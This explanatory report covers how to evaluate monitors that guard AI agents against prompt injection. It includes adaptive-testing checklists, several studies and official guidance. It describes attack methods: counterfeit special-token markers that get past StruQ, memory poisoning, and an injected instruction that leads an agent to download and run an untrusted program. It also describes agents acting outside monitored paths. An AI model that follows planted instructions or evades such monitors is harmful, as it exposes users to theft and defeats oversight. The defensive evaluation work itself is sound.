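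One classification, based on documentation rather than tests, treats Progent and CaMeL as policy engines inside the agent's process. Either could therefore have perfect rules and still miss an action that bypasses the normal tool calls. Progent's developers mention a related gap, which is that Progent can't protect the agent's built-in tools when it runs as a separate proxy. It can protect them when a developer adds Progent to the agent's code.

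The simplest remedy for the invoice company is to remove the paths its assistant doesn't need. An assistant that cannot run programs or open its own network connections has far fewer ways around the payment check. But coverage is only the first of Anderson's requirements, and guardscope counts an action as checked even if the policy wrongly allows it.

### Can recorded runs test multi-step rules?

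Some rules, such as one requiring approval before a deletion, depend on what happened earlier. Kekatos and colleagues wrote such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. They then used MonPoly, an existing program that checks records against rules of this kind, to test whether published benchmark recordings contain enough information to evaluate the rules. They didn't monitor any live agents, so the study doesn't show how an agent would react to being blocked.

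The initial rule set had five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as moving money or sending data outside. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

The false alarms were largely due to the recorded runs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule against unapproved transfers flagged every transfer, as a list of suspicious tool names would have. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything, and better record-keeping would not have helped. In STAC, a collection of 483 multi-step attacks, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three. Neither benchmark records timestamps.

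Where the recordings did contain the necessary facts, a more specific rule reduced false alarms. In banking, replacing the general rule on money transfers with the known-payee rule cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across all the models with banking recordings, the change removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs and added none.

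Recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, show that logs can capture a user's approval. Its agents must ask before changing anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the change. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't measure how well a monitor detects them. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with time limits, such as a consent that expires after 24 hours, only on short logs they wrote themselves. Those tests show that the logic can express such rules, but they don't show whether the rules would catch real attacks.

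They propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. The invoice company could easily log all of these in its simulated mailbox. Its test would also need someone to play the bookkeeper, so the assistant has a person to ask before it pays.

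## Judging a published evaluation and repeating it

Most companies will have to decide how far to trust someone else's results, because few will build their own adaptive attack. A checklist written after the first wave of image-classifier defenses was broken is still the best starting point, though it needs some revision for agents.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues drew their 25-item list from mistakes that had already ruined real evaluations. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. A useless defense could satisfy all the other items, and some of the strongest defenses, such as Madry's adversarially trained network, don't satisfy every item. They also expected the common mistakes to change after 2019.

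Most items apply to agent monitors unchanged. Developers should state a threat model, attack the complete system with full knowledge of its design, use attacks that differ from one another and from those used in training, and report every setting. They should also compare their defense with the true results of older ones, so if a later study cuts a defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, they should cite 80%. Anyone comparing a new monitor with MELON should therefore cite the 95% attack success rate (ASR) that Nasr and colleagues reached, not the original 1.27%.

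Other items assume that the attacker is altering an image, and need changing:

| Item in 2019 | Problem with agents | Version for an agent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Plot success against the permitted distortion | Text has no agreed limit on distortion | Plot success against the number of attempts |
| Check that gradient attacks beat other attacks | Gradient attacks are often the weaker ones on text | Try several kinds of attack and keep the best in each scenario |
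| Run the attack until it stops improving | The company may ban the sender first | Search freely on a copy, then count successes within the stated limits |
| Report accuracy on unaltered images | A monitor can be accurate and still interrupt too much work | Report false alarms and completed tasks at the threshold in use |
| Rotate the image or add noise | Text can't be rotated | Reword, translate, reformat and move the injection |
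| Look for a mathematical proof of robustness | Proofs about neural networks usually cover only specific inputs | Prove what the rules guarantee, then test whether they are the right rules |

On the third item, Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. That is true of attackers working on their own computers, but not of those who have to send each attempt to a company's mailbox.

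The list also has gaps for agents, because an image classifier labels each image separately and keeps no memory between them. Chu names three ways attacks on agents differ. Harm can come from a combination of permitted actions, an attack can bypass the component that holds the defense, and text planted today may take effect weeks later. One attack in the survey, MINJA, plants false records in an agent's memory using only queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. An evaluation that starts every case with an empty memory cannot detect this. The list also doesn't cover who decides whether an attack worked, which is easy to judge for an image label but hard for an agent.

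### Ten questions

A buyer, reviewer or regulator can use the revised checklist as a series of questions. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later figures irrelevant.

| Question | Answer that should raise doubt |
|---|---|
| 1. Which attacker, which harm and how many attempts does the claim cover? | "It blocks prompt injection." |
| 2. Did the test use the agent, tools and settings that the customer will use? | The vendor tested the monitor alone, or with another model |
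| 3. Can the agent act without the monitor seeing it? | The vendor lists the actions it checks but not the ones it misses |
| 4. Did the attackers know the design and learn from failures? | The attacks came from a public benchmark or were built for another defense |
| 5. How often did the same attacks work with the monitor off? | Nobody measured it, or the rate was already near zero |
| 6. Had the attackers stopped making progress when the test ended? | They made one attempt per case, or the success rate was still rising |
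| 7. Who decided that an attack had succeeded? | A language model whose verdicts nobody checked |
| 8. What did the monitor cost legitimate users at the same settings? | The vendor gives only an AUC, or no false alarm rate |
| 9. Can an outsider repeat the test? | The code, settings and failed runs are all secret |
| 10. What has changed since, and what would trigger a new test? | The result has no date or version number |

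Adding up the answers to get a score would be misleading, because a monitor with nine good answers and a bad one to question 3 may be useless if the attacker can use the unmonitored path.

Question 4 rules out more evaluations than any other question. A vendor may reply that it ran a million ordinary cases without a failure. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for the failing input may find it quickly.

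The options for responding to a bad answer depend on who is asking. A reviewer can demand the missing experiment. A buyer can ask for a trial on a copy of its own mailbox, or refuse to raise the payment ceiling until someone has run the missing experiment. A regulator may be able to demand records that neither the reviewer nor the buyer could see.

### A laboratory's evaluation

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 does well on several of these questions. Its hardest test ran Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker against Anthropic's probes. For that test, the card gives the attacker's budget, includes results with the probes off for comparison, and counts both attempts and scenarios.

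The results support the claim that the probes slow this attacker down, but not that they stop it. The probes saved only two of 40 scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The card is weak on question 8 because its injection results omit the probes' false alarms. It is also weak on question 9, because an outside researcher probably can't switch the probes off to repeat the comparison. The invoice company would also object under question 2, because all the scenarios were about coding. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so a customer who uses the newer model is relying on a test of the older one.

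### An academic evaluation

In 2025, Jia and colleagues tested other people's defenses, including StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore planted instructions. Their developers had measured attack success mostly with a single injected instruction, "Print exactly Hacked!", and reported scores close to zero. Jia and colleagues used thousands of combinations of legitimate and injected tasks. On smaller samples of these combinations, the standard gradient attack GCG, without any adaptation, scored at least 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ on both of their benchmarks.

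Jia and colleagues' adaptive attack shows knowledge of the design. Both defenses use special tokens to mark where instructions end and data begins, and delete those tokens from outside text so that nobody can forge them. Jia and colleagues searched the model's vocabulary for the tokens with the most similar representations to the special ones and used them as fake markers.

They also ran the same attacks on the undefended model, which helps explain a puzzling result. The table shows their handwritten attack's scores on one benchmark.

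| | Original attack | With counterfeit markers |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The counterfeit markers weakened the attack against every model they didn't fool, which is why SecAlign seems, from the last row alone, to have resisted the adaptive attack better than the original attack. As a share of the score without a defense, the attack's score rose only from 12% to 13% against SecAlign, so the markers made almost no difference there. Against StruQ it rose from 6% to 29%, a much larger loss of protection than the rise from 0.03 to 0.09 suggests.

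Jia and colleagues had no undefended version of GPT-4o mini for comparison, because OpenAI had trained the model with a method called Instruction Hierarchy. The original attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. When the model received tasks of the same kind openly, it scored 0.71 and 0.73, so it carried out injected tasks about as well as legitimate ones. That is strong evidence that the training didn't stop these injections. It is weaker evidence about payments, because the injected tasks were harmless exercises such as spotting spam, and a model may be less likely to follow an instruction to move money.

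Question 9 also matters here. The paper's formula for attacking detectors subtracts a term that, according to the text, the attacker should make small, so minimising the formula as printed would make that term larger. Jia and colleagues released their code, so readers can check what the attack actually did.

The study therefore gives good reason to reject several earlier claims of success, but the invoice company can't use it to estimate its own risk, because none of the tests involved an agent with tools and the gradient attacks covered few cases.

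### What official guidance asks for

None of the main American, British or European documents requires a business like the invoice company to test its monitor against adaptive attacks, though several recommend something close to it.

In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025) says that "new mitigations should be tested adversarially" and that researchers who propose a defense should also try to break it. NIST acknowledges that this is often difficult and slow, and says the difficulty is why many defenses look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. It also recommends that developers assess robustness together with other qualities such as accuracy, because a defense can improve one while worsening another.

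Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor on 9 November 2026 and will take comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026). NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides, so it may matter more to buyers in a year or two than it does now.

The plainest call for adaptive testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its technical blog post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* lists "Evaluations need to be adaptive" as one of four lessons, but the post is not binding. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing agents, and its Federal Register notice (2026) mentions technical guidelines as one possible use of the replies. Many trade groups answered that guidance should stay voluntary, according to the Technology Policy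 Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). One group, representing app developers, warned against rules that assume the computing capacity of the largest companies. That is a fair concern about adaptive testing, which takes far more resources than replaying a fixed list of attacks.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA went a little further in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to "test and red-team SI control measures with humans and SI systems" before deployment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for advanced AI.) The practices are voluntary, and this one doesn't specify that the attackers should know the design or learn from failures. The agencies were also concerned mainly with agents that exceed their instructions on their own.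 They class actions caused by prompt injection as "instructed", so those aren't the main subject of their advice.

In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what a safeguard must achieve, gather evidence that it does so, and plan how to reassess it after release. The principles deal with users who misuse a model, but the same steps suit safeguards against outsiders who hijack an agent.

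The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. Its signatories promise safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. A developer could hardly show this without attacking the mitigation, but the phrase doesn't specify how much the attackers must know or how often they may try. The relevant chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, so it wouldn't normally cover a firm that sells a payment monitor.

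### Should developers publish defenses and attacks?

Vendors may object to the openness sought in Question 9, arguing that it helps criminals. This objection is weaker against disclosing a monitor's design than against disclosing attacks that work on it.

Carlini and colleagues want developers to release their code and trained models, along with a single command that runs the whole defense. A paper rarely has room to describe a defense completely, so outsiders who have to rebuild it may end up testing something different. Rebuilding is also slow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long reconstructing the defenses from the 2018 conference as they did attacking them. Keeping a design secret therefore hinders honest testers more than thieves, because testers have to measure the defense properly and a thief needs only one email that works.

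According to NIST's taxonomy, restrictions such as publishing less about a system, limiting the number of queries, and returning less detailed outputs may make attacks harder but can also get in the way of legitimate uses. These restrictions are compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle if the vendor treats them as an extra obstacle and still tests the monitor against someone who knows the design.

A working attack is more dangerous to publish because someone can use it without understanding it. It may also work on products whose makers have never heard of it. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one template worked on nine models, so warning only one company would have left the other companies' customers exposed.

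For ordinary software, researchers usually report a flaw privately, wait for a repair and then publish. Public databases number each flaw so that anyone can check for it. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a similar database of AI vulnerabilities in their replies to CAISI. Such a database would help buyers find out whether a monitor has already failed. But while a software repair often removes the flaw, a retrained monitor may block the reported email and still pass a reworded one, so a closed database entry would show only that the recorded attack had stopped working.

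A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, test procedure, number of attempts and success rates immediately, send working attacks to every vendor they are likely to affect, and publish those attacks after a fixed delay. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep an embarrassing result secret by never finishing the repair.

### When a result expires

NIST cautions in its taxonomy that evaluations measure vulnerability "at a particular moment in time". In June 2026, it also announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). CAISI's experiments from early 2025 illustrate a simpler, practical case for retesting.

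CAISI used AgentDojo to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since replaced. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the upgraded model using a random sample of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although they weren't designed for them.

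The agent had no separate monitor in these tests, but a monitor would also have more harmful actions to catch if a new model followed more injected instructions.

| What changed | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | It may fall for different injections or make different tool calls | A new adaptive search with the monitor on and off, and the false alarm test |
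| The agent's tools | A new tool may do harm in a way the monitor doesn't check | The coverage test, then a search aimed at the new tool |
| The monitor's threshold or training | The old attacks aimed at the old boundary | A new adaptive search and the false alarm test |
| The attackers | Better attack methods work on an unchanged system | A new adaptive search with the strongest attacker available |

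CAISI's work also shows how much a new tool can add to the risk. Its staff gave the agent a command line and added an injection telling it to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent often obeyed, which would let an attacker run any program on the user's computer. If the invoice company gave its assistant a command line, a test that covered only the payment tool would miss this risk.

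The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because it involves no action by the company. Gray Swan's stronger attacker broke twice as many scenarios as its earlier one against the same model and probes, so a buyer who relied on the first result would have underestimated the risk by half.

### Saved attacks as regression tests

Programmers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. A tester can build one for a monitor by saving every successful attack along with the user's request, the state of the mailbox, the versions in use and the monitor's decision. After each update, a program replays every saved attack.

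The tester should replay each attack several times. At the 67% success rate in Jain and colleagues' replay experiment, a single replay would miss a remaining weakness 33% of the time, while five independent replays would miss it only 0.4% of the time. Some attacks work much less often than average, so the tester should first measure how reliably each one beats the old version. The tester should also replay the attacks with the monitor off, in case the new model simply ignores the emails.

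A failed regression test shows that a known attack still works. A pass is much weaker evidence, because new attacks may still succeed. In CAISI's experiment, a regression test of known attacks would have shown a clear improvement in the upgraded model, but new attacks then raised the success rate to 81%. A pass means even less if the developer trained the monitor on the saved attacks, so an evaluator should withhold some of them from the developer.

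The invoice company could replay its saved emails after every update at little cost. It would pay for a new adaptive search when it changes the model, the tools or the monitor, and perhaps twice a year even if it changes nothing, because otherwise it would learn that attackers have improved only after losing money.
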